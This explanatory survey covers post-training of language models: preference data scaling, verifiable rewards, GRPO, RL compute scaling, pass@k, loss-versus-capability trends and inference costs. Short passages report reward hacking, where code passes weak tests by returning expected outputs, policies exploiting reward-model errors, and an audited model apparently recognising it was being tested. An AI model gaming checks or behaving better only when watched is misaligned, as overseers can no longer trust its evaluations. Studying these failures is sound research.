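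Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000 prompts for training the policy against a fixed reward model. Scores in mathematics and coding rose quickly, then levelled off while the reward kept rising. More data did help the reward model. In an experiment with 11,000 mathematics questions, it steadily got better at choosing among 64 answers as the team added questions, and new questions helped more than extra solutions to old ones. People often cite the study as evidence that more preference data hardly helps, and Asghari and colleagues describe it this way, but the limited gains were in training the policy.

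Adding prompts can reduce performance. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell when the percentage of newly collected training data rose from 10 to 20 or 50, and attributes this to a shortage of good prompts.

### Asking for more informative labels

Asghari and colleagues asked how much more a developer could learn from each label. They started with a Gemma model of 9 billion parameters after supervised fine-tuning and used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback stood in for the raters. It scored two answers, converted the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and drew a random choice from that probability. They compared four procedures:

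- Offline training collects all the choices on the original model's answers, then trains the reward model, then the policy.
- Periodic training starts again from the original weights after every 25,600 choices, using all the choices so far. The improved policy writes the next set of answers.
- Online training updates both models after every 64 choices.
- Information-directed exploration, also online, selects the pairs of answers whose comparison should be most informative.

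For the last procedure, the team attached 100 small networks to the reward model. The networks were trained on the same choices but started from different random weights, so their predictions differed where the data was inconclusive. The policy generated 16 answers to each prompt, and the program selected for comparison the pair on which the networks' predictions varied most. When a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the program selected "positive" and "Neutral." A choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would have been useless because both give the same answer.

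Earlier online methods tended to collapse partway through training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to every reinforcement signal, which slightly favours all the sampled answers. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results.

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The win rate is the average probability that the simulated rater prefers the trained model's answer to the original model's, measured on 1,000 new prompts. The tenfold saving comes from both online updates and better questions. It applies only to the number of choices, since the policy has to write many more answers for each choice than in offline training.

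The study's best-known figure, a thousandfold gain at a million labels, is an extrapolation. The team fitted the curve w = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b) to each method's win rate w after n labels, with a and b as fitted constants. The curves predict that offline training would need a billion labels to match the online method's million, which is 5,000 times as many as the team used. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. Offline training would never catch up if it levelled off before reaching the online method's win rate, and the gain could be far smaller than a thousandfold if the online method levelled off.

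The measured tenfold saving is more credible, but the same simulated rater supplied the labels and judged the results. The experiment can detect a policy that exploits errors in the small reward model, but not one that exploits differences between the Gemini-based rater and real people. Careful selection also doesn't always help. Ye and Benton found no benefit in choosing the most informative answers for their proxy's prompt over random ones. However, their prompts could hold only five to ten examples, whereas Asghari and colleagues trained on thousands of selected pairs.

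### What limits this stage

The reward model's accuracy on the policy's current answers limits what this stage adds more than anything else does. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, better proxy reward models moved the peak higher and further out, while the KL penalty didn't. Ye and Benton's policy quickly overoptimised against a proxy trained only on scores, even though that proxy had as many expert judgements as the successful one.

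The number of labels matters mainly because it affects this accuracy. Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, while making four passes over the same 2,000 didn't. Beyond the first tens of thousands, collecting ten times as many labels seems to help less than collecting them on the model's current answers and choosing the pairs well.

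A larger reward model also improves results on some tests, but not all. Hou and colleagues' policy averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks before reinforcement learning. With four answers per prompt, PPO raised the average to 52.3 with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and 53.5 with a 32-billion-parameter one. On a test of general chat, the smaller reward model gave better results, perhaps because the larger one had fitted the noise in human preferences.

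The base model largely determines how good the final answers can be. Training can reinforce only answers that the policy samples, so it will almost never reinforce one that the policy writes once in a million attempts. It can make some rare answers more likely by reinforcing intermediate ones first, but a policy that starts with better answers has a large advantage, though it also has less to gain. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4 per cent for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 per cent for one with 200 billion. The gain also shrank with policy size when the reward model itself had 200 billion parameters, so using a larger reward model of the same kind doesn't solve the problem.

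## Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and what post-training adds

A policy that trains against a reward model for long enough learns to exploit the reward model's errors. For some tasks developers don't need a reward model, because a program can check the answer. Since late 2024 they have used such tasks to train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

### Verifiable rewards

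A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the final answer with the known one. For a coding problem, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It doesn't depend on the steps the model took, so training can reinforce any method that leads to correct answers.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a base model only on problems with checkable answers, without any demonstrations. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students in the United States, rose from about 16 per cent to over 70. Its answers also grew much longer, because those in which it checked its steps or tried a second approach were more often correct.

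DeepSeek avoided neural reward models in this run because it expected the policy to exploit them, but it used them again in the last stage of training the finished assistant. In that stage, automatic checks scored answers to mathematics, code and logic problems, while reward models scored the helpfulness and harmlessness of answers to general requests. The Olmo team likewise used a language model to judge open-ended chat when it trained Olmo 3. Much of what assistants do, such as writing a letter of condolence, has no known answer to check against, so training for it still depends on a reward model, a rubric or a judge.

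Automatic checks can also reward code that doesn't solve the problem. If the tests are weak, code can pass by simply returning the expected outputs, and training will then reinforce the trick. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures the company published in December. A flawed reward in even one environment can make a model more inclined to pursue high scores.

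The same figures include an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training together. The misalignment score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest, so a stronger base model may make such faults less harmful. But the largest model was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could explain some of its good behaviour.

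### A group of eight answers

Most open work on verifiable rewards uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a variant of it. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. Within the group of answers to one prompt, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.43 = −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The update, which uses PPO's clipped objective, makes tokens in the two correct answers more probable and tokens in the other six less probable.

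The size of the push depends on how many answers were correct:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success, but a group in which every answer earns the same reward has no effect on the policy. With groups of eight attempts, if the policy solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, every attempt fails in 92 per cent of groups. If it solves the problem 95 per cent of the time, every attempt succeeds in 66 per cent of groups. Developers therefore look for problems of medium difficulty and have to replace them as the policy improves.

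The original formula is also biased towards long wrong answers. It divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length, so each token in a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens gets a quarter of the penalty of a token in one of 1,000. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that this was one reason answers kept growing during training. Removing the divisions by length and by standard deviation kept accuracy about the same with fewer tokens.

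### How the gains grow with compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how this stage scales, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They measured the share of correct answers on held-out problems during training and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the score before that training starts, and A is the score's ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. A curve that levels off suits the share of correct answers better than the power law that pretraining loss follows, because that share can't exceed 1.

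The formula separates how quickly a recipe improves from the highest performance it can reach. In an invented example, two recipes both start at 0.30, with B = 1. The faster one has a ceiling of 0.55 and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours, while the slower one has a ceiling of 0.61 and a C_mid of 4,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
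| 16,000 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

A developer who compared the two recipes after 4,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong one. Khatri and colleagues found such crossings among real recipes, and used the fitted curves to choose between designs. Their combined recipe, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of about 0.61 with an 8-billion-parameter model. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run predicted the second half well.

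Their experiments sort the main choices as follows:

| Moves the ceiling | Mainly changes the speed |
|---|---|
| Type of loss function | How the loss averages over tokens and answers |
| Numerical precision of the final layer | How the advantages are normalised |
| Size of the model | Order of the problems |
| Batch size | How generation and training overlap |
| Maximum length of an answer | |

Using higher numerical precision in the final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a surprisingly large effect. One program generates the answers and another trains on them, and small rounding differences lead them to compute different probabilities for the same token. PPO's ratio divides one probability by the other, so these errors directly affect the update.

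The choice of loss function matters because PPO's clipping removes some tokens from the gradient. ScaleRL limits the weight of these tokens but still learns from them. Longer answers slowed learning at first but raised the performance ceiling. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters passed the smaller model's ceiling with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute.

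The ceiling applies to one base model, one recipe and one collection of problems. Khatri and colleagues measured it on problems like those in training, so their result doesn't show how much the model improves at other tasks. A developer who adds new kinds of problems may get a different curve.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), which trained models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics, also found that larger models learned more from the same compute, although this advantage levelled off with size. Reusing a limited set of good problems worked nearly as well as using new ones. This differs from pretraining, probably because the policy writes new answers each time it sees an old problem, whereas a repeated web page always has the same text.

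### New ability or better reliability

Researchers disagree about whether this stage teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Most of the evidence comes from a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model writes n answers to a problem and c are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − (number of ways to choose k wrong answers) / (number of ways to choose any k answers)

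With two correct answers out of eight, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models could solve almost everything the trained models could, and they assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions.

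An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves the first problem 30 per cent of the time and the second 2 per cent of the time. After training, the rates are 90 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

| Attempts (k) | Base model, average pass@k | Trained model, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

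Reinforcement learning makes the answers less varied, which helps with the first problem but almost eliminates the unusual approach that solved the second. By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that distilled models, which are trained on a stronger model's solutions, stayed ahead of their base models even with many attempts.

One objection is that a base model can get the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues checked the working on some of the hardest problems by hand and found at least one sound solution for most of them. They also saw the same pattern in coding, where a random guess almost never passes the tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an answer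 only if its reasoning was also correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every k on recent AIME problems. This result depends on another language model's judgement of the reasoning.

Other researchers replied that the runs had been too short. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao et al., 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 updates on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic and instruction following. It prevented a collapse by regularly replacing the KL penalty's reference model with a recent copy of the policy. The trained model almost always solved some logic puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. Gains were smallest where the starting model was already good, and pass@128 fell on some mathematics tests, as in the earlier study.

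Web text contains so much mathematics that nobody can say which solutions a base model has seen. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by inventing functions that transform strings of letters and giving them meaningless names. They first taught a model each function separately. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions then enabled it to handle deeper combinations it had never practised. Neither reinforcement learning on single functions nor supervised training on correct solutions to the two-function problems had this effect. Reinforcement learning therefore seems able to teach a model to combine known steps in new ways.

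Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also controlled all of a model's training data in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only on problems slightly harder than those the model could already solve reliably. It improved reasoning in an unfamiliar setting only if pretraining had included a little text about that setting.

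These experiments partly reconcile the two positions. A short reinforcement learning run on problems that resemble the pretraining text mostly makes the model more reliable. A long run on problems slightly too hard for the base model can teach it to combine its existing skills in new ways. None of the studies shows reinforcement learning teaching a skill that has no basis in pretraining.

Results from one model family also may not hold for others. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score on a standard test by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards, but did little for Llama and Olmo models. The Qwen model apparently already had a good method that almost any training of this kind would bring out. Many studies of verifiable rewards use only Qwen models.

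The distinction also matters less to users than to researchers. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts is useless to someone who can't recognise the right answer, so raising its success rate to nine in ten is a large practical gain.

### Capability at equal pretraining loss

Figures from the laboratories show the size of the practical gain. For each of its models, Anthropic published the base model's loss and the finished model's score on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and 机器之心 report the values. The last column gives scores on the public version of the index, from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

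| Model | Pretraining loss | Index, Anthropic's version | Index, public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

The losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models aren't comparable, because each company used its own test text and units. Within each company, scores rose by 10 to 22 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had the best base model of the four from OpenAI but scored well below o1 and o3, and in the public version its confidence interval doesn't overlap with either of theirs. By these figures, GPT-4.5's better pretraining added about 10 points over GPT-4o, and o3's reinforcement learning added about 22. The 22 points include the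 benefit of the long reasoning that o3 writes at inference, which the index allows.

Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. Ordinary post-training brings out a certain level of ability from a good base model, and heavy reinforcement learning can raise that ability much further.

The same separation appears in newer Claude models:

| Model (2026) | Pretraining loss | Index, Anthropic's version |
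|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the score rose by 4.7 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, it rose by 4.8 points while the loss fell by 0.011. Almost none of the first gain can have come from a lower loss, but better pretraining probably contributed to the second.

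Open models allow a more systematic estimate. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) covers 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's log-perplexity on text newer than its training data, adjusted for tokenizers, and predicted index scores from log-perplexity and release date. At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about half of their improvement (35 to 75 per cent) came from something other than lower loss.

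That half includes better reinforcement learning, longer answers and any improvement in the training text that doesn't show up in the loss. Ivanov doubts whether the estimate applies to closed models. If a shared limit stopped laboratories from lowering their loss, they would put more effort into everything else, and the rate at fixed loss could rise.

The timing of progress also suggests that reinforcement learning mattered. Epoch AI finds that the growth rate of the best index score almost doubled after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by a trend two to three times as fast.

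A 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread on the forum LessWrong, breaks the trend down by company. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If reasoning training caused both changes, Anthropic may have scaled it up later, and its recent speed-up needn't be due to AI helping with research. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already gained almost 8 points at equal loss by February 2025, so if anything came late, it must have been the scale of the training.

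### The faster fall in OpenAI's loss

Until 2026 OpenAI's progress came mostly from post-training. Log-perplexity on its held-out code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, but GPT-5.2, almost three years later, was little better, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. 机器之心 reports that log-perplexity later fell to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November.

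At METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the series, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor between 4 and 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

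The factor depends heavily on the slow period. Most of the earlier fall, about 0.08, came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The fall from GPT-4 to o3, two years later, was only about 0.01. The line for 2022 to 2025 therefore averages a steep drop and a long flat stretch, and starting the series with GPT-4 would make the later acceleration look even greater.

Several objections concern the measurement. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it's unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If the new tokens cover 5 per cent more text on average, equally good predictions would give a loss per token 5 per cent higher, or about 0.95 instead of 0.90. An uncorrected change could hide real progress in 2024 and make the earlier trend look too flat. It couldn't produce a fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

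The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that it is. Ord also pointed out that newer models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. Among the open models that Ivanov tested, log-perplexities on code, web text and other material were closely correlated, and the choice of text hardly affected the results. That makes Ord's second concern less likely to explain a fall this large, although nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test on its models.

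One can also accept the fall but dispute what it means. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Another large run about five or six months later would fit the usual length of such runs, three to four months. If gw is right, the fall should slow once the backlog is used up, whereas it should continue if AI systems are speeding up the research. The further drop to 0.732 in November doesn't yet show which explanation is right. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki thinks another burst of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

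Anthropic's curve gives some support to the idea of a backlog. Its loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 to 0.279 by mid-2024, and 机器之心 gives no lower figure before 2026. The average fall between March 2023 and February 2025 was about 0.018 a year. From April to November 2026, including unreleased models, the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's had been so flat before.

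The capability indexes show no matching acceleration in 2026. Techkoll describes an explanation that METR researchers proposed in a note of 5 December. Models differ in how well the base model predicts text and in how effectively they use many output tokens, and the indexes don't limit how many they use. Suppose a company's models gain 10 index points in one year from better use of long answers and none from lower loss, then gain 5 points from each the next year. The index would rise by 10 points in both years, but the loss would fall only in the second.

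This fits OpenAI's history, with its flat loss and rapid gains from reasoning models in 2024 and 2025. But METR presents it as a hypothesis, in a kind of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. One could test this by limiting all the models to the same short answers and seeing whether an acceleration appears in 2026. OpenAI also said, according to overfeed.news, that reasoning before an answer doesn't lower a model's perplexity, so the loss series can't measure this skill.

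Loss would become less informative if laboratories agreed to limit how low it could go. A developer could raise its model's loss by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or by adding a second training objective, without weakening the finished model. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose little by doing this. It could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or misreporting the results.

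### What a pretraining budget supports

A developer planning a run needs to know what score a model can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and good post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from about 5,000 existing benchmark results and 2,000 new ones. The study fits a curve near the top of the range of scores, because an average would mix good and bad post-training. A curve for the 98th percentile, for example, lies above all but 2 per cent of the models at each level of compute. The curves are S-shaped, like those for reinforcement learning, and can only rise as compute grows.

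The team fitted the curves to older models and tested them on newer ones. On most tasks the limit hardly moved. Newer post-training brought more models close to the limit for their pretraining compute, but few beyond it. The exception was mathematical reasoning, where the limit kept rising with each generation of models. Mathematics has the most checkable training problems, so the limit rose where one would expect if verifiable rewards were responsible. The team also looked for signs that test questions had leaked into training data, which could be another reason for the rising mathematics scores.

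Using these estimates for planning requires some caution. Pretraining compute excludes the compute used for synthetic text and distillation, so a small model that learned from a much larger one looks more efficient than it is. The data also come mainly from open models, whose developers have spent less on reinforcement learning than the leading laboratories.

The stable limits can be reconciled with the gain of 6.9 points a year that Ivanov found at fixed log-perplexity. Ivanov included only reasoning models, and the index gives considerable weight to mathematics and coding. The two studies also hold different things fixed. Better text and network designs lower the loss that a given compute budget can reach, so two base models with equal pretraining compute can differ greatly.

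## What inference costs and what it adds

A developer trains a model once but pays for inference every time someone uses it. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so the cost of running a model now influences how developers train it.

### From prompt to answer

The model first processes all the tokens in the prompt in parallel, a stage called prefill. In the next stage, called decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. The attention layers need the keys and values of all earlier tokens. These don't change as the text grows, so the program stores them in a key-value cache. Without the cache, the model would have to process the whole text again for every new token.

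The running example, with 8 billion parameters, needs about 16 billion operations per token, or two per parameter. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform 989.5 trillion operations per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, according to Singh (2026) in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*. At full speed, the chip processes a prompt of 10,000 tokens in about 0.16 seconds, not counting attention.

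Decoding is much slower than prefill. At two bytes each, the weights take up 16 GB, and the chip must reread them all for every new token. Reading takes 4.8 milliseconds and the arithmetic only 0.016, so memory traffic limits the speed to about 209 tokens per second. Generating a 1,000-token answer takes 4.8 seconds, 30 times as long as processing a 10,000-token prompt. As *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, prefill avoids this problem because the chip uses each weight for many tokens after reading it.

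*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Amazon's price for Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

### Memory for keys and values

For each token, the example model stores a key and a value in every layer for each of its eight key-value heads:

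2 × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

At 128,000 tokens, the cache takes 16.8 GB, slightly more than the weights. It would be four times larger if the attention heads didn't share keys and values. In an example from *PackKV* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model without this sharing needs 50 GB of cache for 100,000 tokens.

A provider can serve several users at once, so that the chip reads the weights once per step for all of them. But each user has a separate cache. The table shows the best possible results for one H100 at a rent of $2 an hour, the price that Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, assumes:

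| Users at once | Text per user | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very short | 16 GB | 209 | $2.65 |
| 32 | 4,000 tokens | 33 GB | 102 | $0.17 |
| 3 | 128,000 tokens | 66 GB | 50 | $3.67 |

The chip's 80 GB of memory can hold the weights and only three of the longest texts. This makes a token in a very long text about 20 times as expensive as one in a short text.

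For short texts, Erdil finds the best number of users per chip by setting the time spent reading the weights equal to the time spent on arithmetic. With two bytes per weight, this gives 989.5/3.35, or about 295 users. Adding more would slow everyone down without lowering the cost. For longer texts, reading the caches takes up most of the time with far fewer than 295 users. According to Singh, with 32 users, reading the caches takes as long as reading the weights when each text reaches 3,800 tokens.

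Splitting the model across several chips speeds it up because each chip reads only part of the weights, but the chips have to exchange results in every layer. In Erdil's simplest model of this trade-off, the example runs fastest on about 11 chips, at roughly 970 tokens per second, and each token costs about 2.4 times the minimum.

Providers can also shrink the cache. Storing its numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 would make the 32-user case about 1.6 times as fast. Singh reports that with simple methods, quality falls faster and faster below 4 bits. If many requests begin with the same instructions, the provider can store the keys and values for those instructions once and skip their prefill in later requests, with no loss of quality.

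### Training past the Chinchilla ratio

The Chinchilla formula minimises loss for a given training budget and ignores the cost of running the model. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, instead fixed the loss and minimised the total compute for training and use:

6ND + 2NT

T is the number of tokens the model will process for users over its lifetime. Setting the derivative to zero along a line of constant loss gives

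a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b × (1 + T/(3D))

With T = 0, this reduces to the earlier condition for the best split. As T grows, the best model becomes smaller and trains on more text. In one example from Sardana and colleagues, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text would save 17 per cent of the total compute.

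Meta's Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter, which is 94 times the Chinchilla ratio. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, a model of 34 billion parameters would reach the same loss with only 645 billion tokens. The table compares their total compute in FLOP:

| Tokens served | 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion training tokens | 34 billion parameters, 645 billion training tokens |
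|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 11 trillion | 9.0 × 10²³ | 9.0 × 10²³ |
| 190 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |

The smaller model needs 5.5 times as much training compute, but it uses less compute overall after about 11 trillion tokens of use. By the condition above, its combination of size and amount of training text is best for a lifetime of about 190 trillion tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) similarly explains that its small models were trained for so long because they perform better than compute-optimal models at the same inference budget. Counting operations also understates the smaller model's advantage, since the larger model's weights would fill 68 of an H100's 80 GB and leave little room for caches.

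However, the formula is probably too optimistic about such long training. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling, but formulas fitted at ordinary token-to-parameter ratios overestimated how much the extra text helped. If that holds here, a model smaller than 34 billion parameters would match Llama 3 8B, and the break-even point would come later.

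*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that model sizes are shrinking by about 42 per cent a year relative to the Chinchilla optimum. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, from 2025, was trained on about 850 tokens per parameter.

Very long pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about the same as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

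In smaller models, adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage the longer the model had trained. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so it may disrupt more of what a heavily trained model has learned. The team saw no such decline in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, half of Olmo 3's ratio, so the effect on current models of that size is unknown.

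The case for small models is stronger if the developer plans to sample many answers to each question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for the number of samples to the Chinchilla formula and compares models with equal training and inference budgets. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, a passage counted as solved if any attempt was right. A model of 37 million parameters solved 49.9 per cent of passages with about 27 attempts at each, while the best model near the Chinchilla ratio, with 455 million parameters and about two attempts, solved 27.3 per cent. Fine-tuning reduced the recommended amount of extra training but didn't reverse the result. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters.

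### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Writing reasoning tokens gives a model more computation before it answers and lets later steps build on earlier results. For the example model with a single user, 10,000 reasoning tokens take about 50 seconds.

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two older open models with 32 billion parameters on AIME problems. Their accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell. Ruiloba Portilla finds that newer models can generally use more tokens before their scores level off.

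The other approach is to sample several answers. If a model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, 16 attempts will include at least one correct answer 81 per cent of the time, but the system still has to identify it. A majority vote works when the right answer is also the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 40 per cent, more samples make the vote less likely to be right. A verifier, such as a test suite, can pick out a correct answer even when it is rare.

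A reward model can score answers that no program can check, but using it to choose among many candidates risks overoptimisation. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also describes methods that score unfinished answers so that more compute can go to the promising ones.

Yang and colleagues show how much depends on selection. They had the model GLM-5 write three programs for each of 100 coding tasks, then compared ways of choosing one:

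| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| A single attempt | 66 |
| Three programs, GLM-5 chooses | 55 |
| The same, but keep the first program if GLM-5 makes no valid choice | 78 |
| Three programs, choose by the task's example tests | 87 |
| At least one of the three is correct | 88 |

GLM-5 had written a correct program for 88 tasks, but using it as the judge gave a worse result than a single attempt. Most of the loss came from cases where it returned no valid choice. Using the example tests instead required no further model output and recovered almost every correct program.

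Extra inference may also cost more than using a better model. On 60 mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues compared the cheap model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Claude Opus 5.5. The last column uses a measure from *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), the average cost divided by the accuracy:

| Method | Correct | Cost per problem | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, one attempt | 46 | $0.051 | $0.07 |
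| Flash, three attempts and a judge | 52 | $0.176 | $0.20 |
| Opus 5.5, one attempt | 57 | $0.103 | $0.11 |

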